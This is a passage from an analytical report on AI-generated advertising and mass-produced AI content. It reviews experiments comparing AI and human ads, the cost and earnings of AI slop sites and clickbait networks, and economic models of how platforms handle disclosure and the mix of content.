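The system's 51% lead over the designer was a gap of 0.33 percentage points. A second set of AI images, chosen only for looks, averaged 0.78%, so about 0.20 points of the gap came from choosing images for clicks and suitability instead of beauty. The designer had no comparable system for finding out which designs people clicked on. There was also only one designer, and a better or worse one could have changed the result a great deal.

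Eighteen months later, the company tested the AI images again, without retraining the system, against its current human-designed campaign. The AI images had a CTR of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the human ones. INFORMS presents this as confirmation that what the system had learned still worked, but the AI images' lead had shrunk from 51% to 4%. The two leads aren't strictly comparable, because the later test used different human designs and ran in the booking season, when people already wanted what the company sold. Reliably detecting a gap as small as the later one would take roughly 260,000 impressions per campaign.

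Other work also finds that AI image models make effective ads when trained on what audiences like. The University of Hamburg's *New Paper in the Journal of Marketing* (2025) describes models trained for goals such as attracting attention or raising interest in buying, whose ads often beat traditional ones. Miller's *Can AI Design a Better Ad?* (2026) reports a similar result for a generator tuned on consumer reactions, except when a product needed to surprise people to stand out. That exception makes sense, because past reactions are a better guide to what people already like than to what would surprise them.

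### Where AI ads did no better or worse

The clearest result in favor of human ads comes from Adam Peruta and Carrie Riby of Syracuse University, who worked with the research firm Ipsos. They started with ten 30-second commercials for brands such as Cheerios, Fiat and Visa. They chose ads from before 2021 to make sure that none had been made with AI, according to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026). Google's Gemini reconstructed a creative brief from each commercial, then wrote a new concept and a shot list. OpenAI's Sora 2 turned the shot list into a video. The team discarded videos with obvious faults, such as disfigured bodies, but didn't edit the rest.

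For *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026), Ipsos tested the 20 ads on 3,000 US consumers in a distracting setting meant to resemble ordinary viewing. The human ads scored 14% higher on an index that predicts short-term sales and 17% higher on one for the long-term strength of the brand. Viewers were also more likely to call them entertaining (55% vs. 48%). Few people recognized the AI ads. Ipsos found that 25% were at least somewhat confident the ads were AI-made, while Syracuse University puts the share at 13%, the same as the share who suspected the human ads. Prejudice against AI therefore can't explain much of the gap.

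The AI ads did best when they presented a simple problem and its solution, as in the Febreze ad, and did badly when the brief called for playful rebellion, as in the Fiat ad. For Cheerios, both versions ranked near the top of Ipsos's database.

The study had many participants but only ten pairs of ads. One of the human ads, a holiday story for the pet-supply company Chewy, was the most effective of all 20, and a different ten brands might have given a noticeably different average. The comparison also favored the human ads because Gemini derived each brief from the finished commercial, so the AI system was working from a description of somebody else's idea. Some viewers may also have seen the originals on television. Peruta (2026) warned in *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, that AI may be less effective than marketers think. That warning is reasonable for AI working alone, but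 an agency would normally rewrite the script and recut the film.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how generative AI affected sales at a large online retailer. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the retailer tested it in seven parts of its business, each in a randomized experiment. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by as much as 16.3%, and AI-assisted search and product descriptions raised them by about 2% to 3%. AI-written push notifications and titles for Google ads had no detectable effect on sales.

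Fang and colleagues think AI's effect depends on what it replaces. Shoppers without the chatbot got no live help before buying, so almost any competent answer was an improvement. In most of the other cases, AI competed with work people already did. Two of the researchers had consulted for the retailer and a third was an employee, but bias wouldn't obviously explain a null result in advertising.

### Why the results differ

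AI ads can win when researchers ask for opinions as well as when they measure clicks, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to choose between a human-made and an AI-made ad for a fictional phone, without saying which was which. People chose the AI ads, which had text by language models and pictures by Midjourney, 59.1% of the time. The AI ads did best when they appealed to expert authority (63.0%) or the product's popularity (62.5%), and had no clear advantage when they stressed scarcity (51.5%).

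The choice of competitors explains more:

| Source | AI ads | Human ads | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Stern | New pictures for beauty products | Experts' designs | Clicks | AI up to 19% higher |
| Exner and colleagues | Pictures that advertisers picked from a tool's suggestions | The same advertisers' own pictures | Clicks | No clear difference |
| INFORMS | Pictures found through repeated testing | One designer's pictures, then a later campaign | Clicks | AI 51% higher, then 4% |
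| Ipsos | Unedited videos | Major brands' finished commercials | Predicted short-term sales | Human ads 14% higher |
| Fang and colleagues | Notifications and Google ad titles | The retailer's usual versions | Sales | No detectable difference |
| Meguellati and colleagues | One researcher's picks from three language models' output | Human-made phone ads | Stated preference | AI chosen by 59% |

AI had its largest lead when a system searched through many images and competed against one designer. It tied when ordinary advertisers picked AI images to run beside their own, and lost when nobody improved its output and it competed against professional commercials for well-known brands. The 50-email test also fits this pattern, since the best AI version led by 45% although a typical one was no better than a typical human version.

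These studies also differ in other ways, so the pattern isn't proof. A still picture needs to catch the eye, while a 30-second film usually has to tell a story, and the AI models ranged from 2023 image generators to Sora 2. But an advertiser should probably expect better results from making and testing many AI versions than from replacing its designer with a model and running the first result.

Clicks also depend on who sees an ad, and the platform's software may find a better audience for one ad than for another. The same problem affected AdLlama's training data. Exner and colleagues argue that advertisers care about the combined effect of the ad and its audience, and they found the same pattern in the first few days of a campaign, before the software had learned much. Even so, it is hard to judge the quality of a picture from clicks alone.

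### What happens when people know

The NYU–Emory researchers also ran ads with a label disclosing the use of AI. These ads had a click-through rate of 2.56%, according to Dataïads, about 31% lower than the 3.73% for human ads. NYU Stern describes the difference as the effect of disclosing AI use, but the comparison is with unlabeled human ads, as The Decoder points out, not with the same AI ads without a label.

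If the labeled ads had all been new AI creations, the right comparison would be with 4.44%, and the drop would be 42%. But some were edited human designs, which did about as well as the originals when they had no label. The label itself therefore probably caused a drop of between 31% and 42%. Part of that drop may have nothing to do with AI, since any extra words on a small banner can distract from the product. An ad labeled "designed in our studio" would have been a useful control.

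Most of the viewers in Peruta's study who learned that an ad was AI-made said this didn't change their opinion of the brand or their trust in it, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, but 79% said companies should have to disclose their use of AI. These answers don't necessarily conflict with the fall in clicks, because a person may think no less of a brand and still scroll past an ad that looks slightly less authentic.

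The kind of ad also matters. *Why some AI ads feel creepy while others work* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes two experiments with emotional AI videos by Choi and Magee of the University of Mississippi. Disclosing the use of AI could make the videos seem eerier and less effective, but the reaction was weaker when viewers could see why the campaign used AI. The reason is obvious in a surreal drinks commercial but not in a tearful family reunion, where viewers may resent the use of AI to move them.

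Well-known failures of AI-made ads are poor evidence of how ordinary buyers react. Ipsos attributes the backlash against brands caught using AI without disclosure to an "informed minority" with a large audience. Landymore's verdict that Coca-Cola's Christmas film looked like garbage is one critic's opinion and doesn't show whether the film reduced sales.

Meguellati and colleagues report a "detection penalty" of 21.2 percentage points in support for AI ads among people who correctly identified them. But participants chose their favorite ad before guessing which one was AI-made, so some may have guessed that an ad was AI-made because they already disliked it.

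### What tailoring adds

To measure what tailoring adds, researchers have to show similar people a tailored message and a general message of equal quality. Many studies instead compare a tailored AI message with a human-written one, so they can't separate the benefit of tailoring from the benefit of better writing.

In an earlier experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote one-line phone ads for people high in openness (a taste for new ideas and experiences) and for people high in neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). The researchers showed them to 400 people alongside human-written ads for the same two traits. The AI ads received 51.1% of the choices and the human ads 48.9%, roughly a tie. Because both sets of ads were tailored, the experiment doesn't measure how much tailoring helps.

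The ratings are more informative. On a five-point scale, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 after seeing the AI's openness ad, compared with 3.69 for other people. The neuroticism ad scored lower with its intended audience (3.77) than with everyone else (4.15), though that difference could be due to chance. Reminding anxious people of their worries may put them off. It is also uncertain whether tailoring caused the openness result, because people who like new things may be keener on any new phone, and the experiment included no general ad for comparison.

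The two experiments by Meguellati and colleagues also can't show that a good general ad beats a tailored one, although the paper's subtitle describes a move "from personalization parity to persuasion superiority". The first used GPT-3.5 and text alone, while the second used 2025 models and added pictures. The tasks and human opponents also differed.

Earlier research was more favorable to tailoring. In 2024, Matz and colleagues found in four studies that ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than unmatched ones. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, when given demographic details about its debate opponent, was more persuasive than a human about two-thirds of the time, though this again compares tailored AI arguments with a person's.

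Studies that separate message quality from personalization usually find that quality accounts for most of the effect. Meguellati and colleagues cite research by Argyle and colleagues in which AI messages changed attitudes, but personalizing them added only modestly to a well-made general message. They also cite work by Hackenburg and colleagues on political persuasion, in which GPT-4 did as well as professional campaigners overall and adapting its messages to a persona added little on average. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) likewise cites large studies in which targeting individuals added little to strong general prompts.

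*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Tailored messages raised more money than general ones in one study but not in the other, and messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than general ones. A retired man who receives an appeal written for a young mother can tell that it isn't for him, whereas a general appeal doesn't exclude him.

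The average gain from tailoring therefore depends on how often the advertiser guesses correctly:

average gain = a × g − (1 − a) × l

The average gain from tailoring is a × g − (1 − a) × l, where a is the share of people whose traits the advertiser gets right, g is the gain when the match is right and l is the loss when it is wrong. If g and l are both 6% and the advertiser is right 60% of the time, the average gain is 0.6 × 6% − 0.4 × 6% = 1.2%. A general message that is 6% better for everyone would bring five times as much and require no personal data. Tailoring is more promising when the advertiser knows something definite, such as the book a customer is searching for, than when it has to infer a personality.

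Novelty may inflate the gains from tailoring too. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research by Kumar and Kapoor on personalized AI video ads. Kumar and Kapoor caution that the videos may have drawn clicks because they were unusual, and that the effect could fade as more companies make them. People also put a lot of work into those videos, so a fully automatic system might not do as well.

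Tailored ads inside a chatbot's answers can work because people don't notice them. Tang and colleagues found that people often missed such ads when they were unlabeled, according to a summary by Meguellati and colleagues. When the researchers disclosed the ads, people trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. If an ad works only when readers mistake it for advice, its success is weak evidence that they wanted it.

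### From clicks to sales

Extra clicks are worth little to an advertiser if people click only out of curiosity. If the click-through rate rose 19% but the conversion rate fell 16%, the number of conversions per ad shown would stay about the same (1.19 × 0.84 ≈ 1).

Most of these studies were too small to detect such a fall. In the NYU–Emory campaign, an equal split would have given each condition 400 to 500 clicks, or eight to ten sales at a conversion rate of 2%. Reliably detecting a fall from 2% to 1.68% would take around 28,000 clicks for each kind of ad.

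In the Taboola data, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in conversions per click among ads meant to produce purchases. Their estimate favors AI images, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% lower to 46% higher. Taboola nevertheless told advertisers that they don't have to give up conversions to get cheaper production. This may well be true, but the study didn't rule out a small loss.

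Whether people like an ad, or the software behind it, is a poor substitute for sales data. *Sensed but Not Told* reports experiments that varied the emotional language and personality of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. The changes affected people's trust and sense of empathy but did not consistently affect whether they donated.

More sales don't necessarily leave buyers better off. Fang and colleagues distinguish between information, which helps shoppers find and understand a product, and persuasion, which makes it more attractive without telling them anything useful. A seller's sales figures would look the same whether a clearer description led someone to the right pair of shoes or a more flattering picture led them away from a better pair in the next ad.

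In the retail experiments, customers didn't return more products or give lower ratings when AI raised sales, which is evidence against outright deception. But returns and ratings show only whether a product disappointed the buyer, who may never learn that a better one was available. We can also learn little from them about advertising, where AI had no detectable effect on sales.

### When rivals use the same tools

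Experiments usually measure what an advertiser gains by being one of the few with a better ad. That advantage can disappear in an auction once others have the same tool. In the earlier auction example, a better ad raised the value of a $1 bid from $6.50 to $7.60 per thousand impressions. Suppose two bookstores each make $1 from a click and bid all of it. With their old ads, the winner has to pay $6.50 to beat the other, so it makes no profit.

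If one store switches to a better AI picture, it still pays $6.50 per thousand impressions and makes a $1.10 profit on them. Once the second store starts using the same tool, the winning store has to pay $7.60 and its profit returns to zero. The platform's income rises by 17%.

Real advertisers differ in what they sell and what a click is worth to them, so competition usually won't take the whole gain. The platform's gain is also uncertain. If people clicked on the AI pictures because they stood out, the click-through rate may fall back towards its old level once every ad looks that way.

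Savings on production are more likely to last. An AI picture that performs only as well as a designer's is still worthwhile for a store that gets it free, even if every competitor gets one too. But competitors can spend their savings on higher bids or more ads. Fang and colleagues note that competition could offset the gains from AI as an industry adopts it, or that different uses of AI within a company could reinforce each other. Their short experiments within a single retailer can't show which effect will be stronger.

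## What mass producers of AI content spend and earn

Someone who makes AI videos or articles for advertising money earns this profit on each item:

profit per item = CPM × expected views ÷ 1,000 − production cost

CPM here means the producer's own income per thousand views, after the platform has taken its share. An item breaks even when its income equals its cost:

break-even views = 1,000 × production cost ÷ CPM

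At a CPM of $1, an item that cost $50 to make needs 50,000 views to break even, and one that cost 10 cents needs 100. Most amateurs will never reach 50,000 views, but a post can get 100 if the recommender system shows it to a small test audience. The same arithmetic applies to AI songs on streaming services that pay per play.

### Why producers make so many items

Most posts get hardly any views and a few get millions. Suppose one post in 1,000 gets a million views and the rest get 20 each. The average is then about 1,020 views, worth $1.02 at $1 per 1,000 views. A producer who spends 10 cents per post makes an average profit of 92 cents on each, while one who spends $50 per post loses an average of almost $49.

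A producer whose items cost $50 each to make could still make money by predicting the hits and making only those, but prediction is hard even with good data. In Meta's test of 50 versions of an email, the ranker had placed the winner 19th. A producer whose items cost 10 cents each can skip prediction, publish them all and see which ones the recommender system promotes. The producer also learns from the failures what to stop making. Weedon and colleagues describe organized spammers who post large amounts of provocative material until the algorithm rewards some of it, then put their resources into that niche.

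Most small producers lose money despite the average profit of 92 cents an item, even if they are as skilled as large ones. A newcomer who makes 100 items spends $10 and has a 90% chance of getting no hit, which leaves an income of $2. The 10% who get a hit earn about $1,000 or more. Someone who makes 3,000 items spends $300 and has a 95% chance of at least one hit, so large operations have a fairly steady income.

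### What an item costs

The best evidence on production costs comes from a network of more than 200 websites whose operators accidentally left their instructions to AI models exposed in the sites' code. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) reported the exposure in *DV Exclusive*, a post for the ad measurement company DoubleVerify, and named the network AutoBait. Each site looked like an independent lifestyle blog.

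AutoBait's system inserts a title and a number of slides into a template. A language model then writes a short headline and 50 to 70 words for each slide, with the most shocking slides first. One sample headline is "A mole with a funny shape". An image model adds a picture meant to look like a casual phone photo. Each slide costs 4 cents, so the longest articles, which have 56 slides, cost $2.24.

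Each slide can hold eight ads, so a reader who clicks through all 56 slides sees up to 448 ads, or more if they linger, because the ads change every few seconds. If advertisers pay 50 cents per thousand ads, that reader brings in 22 cents, and ten such readers cover the cost of the article.

But few people will finish 56 slides about suspicious moles, and the operator has to get them to the page first. AI has cut the cost of making content much more than the cost of finding an audience for it. Some operators pay for visitors. Digiday's *AI 'girlfriend ads' are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that advertise AI-generated companions and send people who click to AI-written pages full of ads from real brands. ("MFA" stands for "made for advertising".) If a click costs the operator 5 cents and the average visitor sees 160 ads, worth 8 cents in total, the operator makes 3 cents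 per visitor and recovers the $2.24 after about 75 visitors. At 8 cents a click, the operator would make no profit, however little the article cost.

Production costs are probably still falling. The price of a given level of AI performance has dropped 13-fold a year over the past five years, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by the institute Epoch AI. At that rate, an item that costs 10 cents to make today would cost less than a cent in a year and break even at about eight views.

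That estimate comes from tests of math, science and games, and the prices of images and video may fall at a different rate. The price decline also slows over time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Producers of slop rarely need the newest model, so the slower rate may be more relevant to them. At that rate, an item that costs 10 cents would cost about 2 cents a year later.

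In the example with one hit per thousand items, that saving would raise the average profit from 92 cents to $1. Cheaper generation therefore adds little to the profit on items that already make money. It matters more for items that almost nobody will see, such as an article on a local bus route or a video in a language with few speakers, because these become worth making.

### A viral video that earned €7

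The fake French coup video got 12 million views on Facebook, which would have been worth $12,000 at a CPM of $1, but its teenage maker in Burkina Faso earned about €7.

That figure is a poor guide to what 12 million views normally pay, because his Facebook page was not yet earning advertising money, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025). The €7 probably came from TikTok, where he had also posted the video. TikTok doesn't normally pay creators in Africa, but he said he had found a way around that. The most he had earned from a clip before then was around €10, for one of a man putting his head into a futuristic haircutting machine.

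He charged the same amount, 7,000 CFA francs, for an hour's lesson in making AI videos, so one lesson brought in more than the coup video. At least five people contacted him in the week after the video spread widely. Weedon and colleagues report that an AI newsreader in one of his earlier fake coup videos gave out the WhatsApp number for the lessons. heise's *Fake news about coup*, citing *Le Monde*, says he made the videos to demonstrate his skills and promote his training. The French president's public complaint about the video also publicized his lessons by helping his page pass 279,000 followers.

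### Who profits from courses and tools

Many others teach people how to make money from AI content. In 2023 and 2024, early operators of French AI news sites sold YouTube tutorials on how to "hack" Google Discover, according to *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025). Manach, the journalist who tracks these sites, thinks the tutorials help explain why the sites multiplied so fast in France. By July 2025, some operators were calling the French market "overcrowded" and looking to other countries.

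A course seller gets paid whether or not the students succeed, and every student who succeeds becomes a new competitor. Someone with a method that reliably earned thousands of dollars a day would have good reason to keep it secret. Selling it makes more sense if the income is unpredictable or already falling. The courses may still teach real skills, but their existence is weak evidence that the methods make money.

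Companies that sell AI tools by subscription earn the same fee whether a customer's video gets ten views or ten million. Weedon and colleagues describe tutorials that teach people to combine several of these tools, for example Claude for research, ElevenLabs for the voice and Kling for the video.

Toolmakers don't always make a profit, though. OpenAI's video-generation app, Sora, was losing roughly $1 million a day while its user numbers fell from about a million to fewer than 500,000. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. The boy in Burkina Faso made his videos on his phone with Sora 2, so OpenAI probably covered part of their cost.

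### Why producers aim at Americans and Europeans

Advertisers bid more to reach people who have more to spend. At the YouTube rates that Weedon and colleagues cite, a video with 10,000 views earns $10 from Pakistani viewers and $50 to $70 from American ones. The video costs the same to make for either audience. A 10-cent video breaks even at 100 views in Pakistan and at 14 to 20 in the United States.

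Fifty dollars is worth more where wages are low, so an operation that wouldn't tempt an American may be a good side job elsewhere. AI also removes much of the language barrier. AutoBait's template specifies "conversational American English" and quizzes that suit American adults. Weedon and colleagues also mention a medical student who made thousands of dollars with AI-generated young women who supported Donald Trump, a subject with an obvious American audience.

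The rate depends partly on where the viewers are, but the producer's location can determine whether a platform pays at all. Platforms have long excluded dozens of countries from their payment programs, although some admitted Nigeria and Ghana in 2024. Creators in excluded countries recommend using a virtual private network, which hides a user's real location, to open an account that appears to be in Europe or North America.

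### The French news sites

Manach's count of AI-generated news sites in French rose from 8,300 in November 2025 to 15,000 by July 2026, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). Some of that increase may come from better detection. Manach looks for sites that share an owner or an advertising account, so finding one can reveal a whole network. Fewer than 300 operators, mostly individuals or tiny firms, launched more than 75% of the sites. About 100 of these operators run more than 20 sites each.

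Manach told Waugh (2025), in *Google promises Discover 'fix' as more fake AI stories top rankings*, that operators who target Discover usually start by buying an expired web address that Google already recommends or lists as news. They install a page design that loads quickly on phones and look for topics that are trending on social networks. They then have an AI model write several articles on each topic, with large pictures and alarming headlines, hoping that one will "pop". Some operators also post the links in Facebook groups or pay click farms to open them, to make the articles appear popular to Google's software. Discover doesn't pay the operators, but they earn money when readers click through to their sites, which carry ads from Google's AdSense service.

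Buying old web addresses predates generative AI. In WNYC Studios' *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, Nebojša Vujinović says he began buying established sites, such as those of closed restaurants, because it was hard to attract readers to a new one. Operators can use AI to write the articles, but they still have to buy or fake the reputation that gets the articles noticed.

The method also works in Britain. In November 2025, a false story about free television licences for people over 60 topped the British Discover rankings, with a potential audience of 2.95 million people. Its web address was "mountainbrooksolarproject". Dozens of sites carried another false story, about bus passes, presumably because each operator hoped Discover would pick their site.

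Some sites don't need many readers because their operators sell links, which raise other websites in search results by making them look more important. The articles mainly exist to make the links look natural. A count of 15,000 sites may therefore include some that aren't competing for readers.

Manach told Jordaan that two of the most successful operators earned more than $2 million in three months, or about $22,000 a day, from a single English-language site on Discover. According to Manach, people stayed on deceptive articles to examine the claims and write complaints, and Google's software wrongly counted that time as interest.

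### Facebook pages that sell their followers' attention

The Facebook pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied in 2024 took longer to earn money. An image of Shrimp Jesus could help a page by attracting followers, even if it earned nothing directly. The operators could later send those followers to websites full of ads, earn commissions on products or lead them to scams.

If a post reaches 10,000 people, 2% of them click a link to the operator's website, and each visit brings in 8 cents, the post earns $16. A scam needs far fewer people, since one victim who loses $200 brings in as much as 200,000 views at $1 per 1,000 views. A scam page can therefore be profitable even if nearly all its followers ignore the link.

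More recent schemes don't spend years collecting followers. PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes an operation called Pushpaganda, which used AI-generated articles to reach people through Discover. It tricked them into allowing browser notifications, through which it sent fake legal threats and financial scams. The notifications let it keep reaching people after a single visit, much as a page can reach its followers.

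### How advertisers pay for sites they never chose

Automated ad buying can place an ad for boots beside an AI-generated slideshow about moles, a placement few companies would choose deliberately. When a reader opens the slideshow, the site sends out an ad request, which offers one ad space on the page. An exchange auctions the space to software that bids on behalf of advertisers, and the site receives the price minus the intermediaries' cut.

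The boot company typically gives the software a target audience and a budget, and its ads may then run on thousands of sites that no one at the company has checked. If someone who likes hiking opens the slideshow, the software may favor the ad space there because reaching the same person on a newspaper's site costs more. The company can exclude sites it knows to be bad, but AutoBait's sites look like ordinary blogs, and operators often move to new addresses once exposed.

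In 2023, the research organization NewsGuard found ads for more than 140 major brands on unreliable AI-written sites, and Google had served 90% of those ads, according to MIT Technology Review's *Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money* (2023).

DoubleVerify's data show rapid growth since then. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that there were more than five times as many AI slop sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and that traffic to them quadrupled. (GEO, or generative engine optimization, means trying to get chatbots to mention a site.) Monthly ad requests from slop pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September.

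If the number of sites grew faster than their total traffic, the average site lost at least a fifth of its visitors, which fits the operators' complaints that the market is overcrowded. Part of the increase in sites may also come from better detection. DoubleVerify sells software that keeps ads off slop sites, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

Ad requests are also a poor measure of income. A page sends one for every ad space, often sends another when the ads change, and earns nothing if no advertiser buys the space. If advertisers had filled every request in September at 50 cents per thousand, all the slop pages in the data together would have earned about $417,000. At $5 per thousand, they would have earned $4.2 million. The site that made $2 million in three months averaged about $670,000 a month by itself, so advertisers probably paid it much more than 50 cents per thousand,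 and DoubleVerify probably sees only part of the market.

### How typical the high earners are

Most people who mass-produce AI content probably earn little from it. Nobody has published figures on how earnings are spread across producers, and the publicized cases are a biased sample because journalists look for striking successes and people who sell courses advertise their best months.

Claims about earnings also tend to become stronger as people repeat them. In July 2025, Manach told Waugh that Discover lets operators "hope to earn thousands of bucks per day". Weedon and colleagues write that creators can earn thousands of euros a day. Jordaan is more careful, saying that some operators earned hundreds or thousands of dollars a day, but doesn't say how many did.

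Audience figures suggest roughly how few sites succeed. *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a press release from GESTE, a French association of online publishers, covers 232 AI-generated news sites that had appeared among Discover's top 1,000 or on Microsoft's MSN portal and that members of an audience panel had visited. Together they reached 23 million people in April 2026. Manach's database held nearly 15,000 sites, so only about 1.5% of them were in this group. Others may have had small audiences or made money from links, and one operator may own several of the successful sites.

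Even those 232 sites get most of their traffic from companies that can cut it off. Google supplied more than 60% and Meta another 17%. Google said in November 2025 that it was working on a fix for this kind of spam in Discover, and YouTube had already stopped sharing advertising revenue with some automated channels. Visitors to the French sites also viewed a third as many pages as visitors to traditional news sites, which leaves fewer chances to show ads.

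DoubleVerify estimated that one of the networks using AI companion ads could bring in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Digiday. The operators' profit would be lower than that, because a network like this has to pay for its own ads.

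## Economic models of a platform when content becomes cheap

A producer working out whether a 10-cent video will break even can take the audience as given, but a study of a whole platform has to account for how everyone responds. When thousands of producers make the same calculation, each item gets fewer views, users change what they click on and the platform changes what it pays for. Economists use equations to model how creators, users and the platform respond to one another. Their conclusions follow from their assumptions, and differ largely because those assumptions differ.

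### One creator's choice

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, start with a creator who is going to make one item, either by hand or with AI. Human work has quality 1 and costs c to make. AI work has quality v and costs δc, where δ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Better work attracts more engagement, so income rises in proportion to quality. If M is what the creator earns from an item of quality 1, after the platform's commission, then:

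profit from human work = M − c

profit from AI work = M × v − δc

Suppose M is $10, c is $8, δ is 0.1 and v is 0.5. Human work brings a profit of $10 − $8 = $2, and AI work brings $5 − $0.80 = $4.20. The creator switches to AI even though quality halves. With these costs, AI work is more profitable whenever its quality is above 0.28.

The creator gains $2.20 from the switch. If the platform takes a 30% commission, its income from the item falls from $4.29 to $2.14. This $2.15 loss nearly offsets the creator's gain, even before counting what viewers lose.

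In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave professional illustrators AI assistance. It sped up the early stages of the work but reduced the benefit of further effort, and many of the illustrators accepted a worse final picture to save time.

Wu and colleagues assume that each creator makes only one item, however cheap production becomes. Their model therefore describes AI work replacing human work, but not a large increase in the amount of content, even though a real creator who used to spend $8 on one video could now make ten for the same amount.

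### When creators admit to using AI

Viewers may value AI work less once they know AI made it. Wu and colleagues use f for the share of its value that AI work keeps when it is labeled. It might be near 0 for personal essays and near 1 for background music. They assume that f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a label removes half of an item's value on average. This is a larger drop than the 31% to 42% fall in clicks on labeled ads in the NYU–Emory campaign.

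The platform has a detector that is right with probability β. If the platform requires disclosure, a creator who hides the use of AI and gets caught loses in two ways. Viewers trust the creator less, which multiplies the item's remaining value by k, and the platform imposes a penalty p:

profit from disclosed AI work = M × f × v − δc

profit from concealed AI work = M × [β(f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v] − δc

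This example uses the earlier numbers, with β at 0.6 and k at 0.8, the values Wu and colleagues use in their illustrations. With no penalty, creators whose f is below 0.33 work by hand, those between 0.33 and 0.77 use AI and hide it, and those above 0.77 use it openly. Concealment is most tempting in the middle range, where a label would hurt creators but getting caught wouldn't ruin them. A penalty of about 91 cents is enough to stop concealment. Creators with an f below 0.56 then work by hand, and the rest use AI openly.

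| | Platform relies on its detector alone | Platform requires disclosure, with a 91-cent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creators using AI | 73% | 44% |
| Average quality (human work = 1) | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Platform's income (100 = before AI) | 55 | 73 |
| Creators' average profit | $2.81 | $2.48 |

In this example the platform gains from the rule and creators lose. Wu and colleagues prove that disclosure always lowers creators' total profit, and that it raises average quality only if AI work is worse than human work. They find that the platform should require disclosure only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. If AI work is too poor for anyone to use, the rule changes nothing. If it is much better than human work, labels drive viewers away from the best items. As AI improves, the most profitable penalty falls from strict to moderate and eventually to zero.

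Better AI can also reduce the platform's income for a while. With a detector alone, the platform's income in the example falls from 100 to 49 as AI quality rises from 0.28 to about 0.7, because creators switch to AI long before its work is as good as theirs. At 0.7, nobody works by hand. Income doesn't return to 100 until AI work is 43% better than human work. The 43% figure would be lower if viewers disliked labels less.

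### A generator that neglects half the audience

AI work can also fail to provide the mix users want, even when it is as good as human work. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) gives the example of pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball. The pictures are all equally good, but users want different breeds, poses and styles.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
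| p | The mix of pictures users want, which is also the mix creators would make by hand |
| g | The mix an AI model produces |
| q | The mix on the platform |
| γ | The platform's share of the income |
| α | A number between 0 and 1 that sets how much more an item earns when its type is scarce |
| w | A bonus the platform pays for any item that earns more than a set threshold |

A creator can either make one picture by hand, of the type they like themselves, at cost c, or take whatever the AI model produces for free. The platform can't tell which pictures are AI-generated. A picture earns its creator (1 − γ) × (p/q)^α, where p is the demand for its type and q is the supply, so scarce types earn more. If α is ½ and a type has a quarter of the supply that demand would justify, each picture of that type earns twice the normal amount.

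Chaimanowong works through a case with two types, which we can think of as dog breeds. Half the users want Labradors and half want Shiba Inus, but the AI model draws a Labrador 90% of the time. Suppose α is ½, the platform keeps 85% of the income, and making a picture by hand costs what it normally earns. Then 95% of creators use AI, and only 14% of the pictures show Shibas. A few people still draw Shibas by hand, because each picture earns 87% more than normal.

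With one exception, the platform cannot restore the mix by paying the bonus w. If the pictures did match what users want, every picture would earn the same amount, whichever breed it showed. The bonus would go to all of them or to none, including AI pictures, so creators would do better by taking a free AI picture than by paying to make one. They would switch, and Labradors would take over again. The exception is an AI model whose own mix already matches demand, because the switch would then do no harm.

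Chaimanowong proves this for bonuses that depend on what an item earns, and it doesn't hold for every payment. In the two-breed case, a bonus reserved for Shibas could restore the mix exactly. But the platform would have to know in advance what the AI model neglects, which is much harder when the gaps are in fine details of style.

A bonus based on earnings can still bring the mix as close to demand as the platform likes. The platform just won't want to go that far:

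| | No bonus | Most profitable bonus | Bonus that nearly matches demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shibas among the pictures | 14% | 28% | Almost 50% |
| Creators using AI | 95% | 80% | About 56% |
| Platform's profit (100 = before AI) | 92 | 94 | 90 |

Even when the mix is almost perfect, more than half of the creators use AI, because AI-made Labradors suit people who want Labradors.

A slightly better AI model can drive human creators out of their last niche long before it serves that niche well. In an example with pictures of Shiba dogs, once the model draws Shibas about 14% of the time, nobody makes them by hand unless the platform pays a bonus. At 20%, the platform earns the most by paying nothing and leaving all content to AI, although half its users still want Shibas.

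Chaimanowong also ran simulations with a small AI model trained on artificial data. A bonus raised the platform's profit by about 3%. In a longer simulation, each new AI model learned only from the platform's content in the previous period. Without a bonus, the content drifted over ten periods towards a middle ground that few users wanted. The best bonus tested raised total profit by about 8%.

The weak point is the assumption that people who use AI take whatever it gives them. A creator who notices that Shibas pay well can ask for one. Chaimanowong answers that each request creates a narrower market with its own gaps, which take effort to close. This is reasonable for fine details, but mass producers already choose subjects that have recently earned money, so they would probably soon close a gap as wide as the one for Shibas.

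### Lemons and crowded feeds

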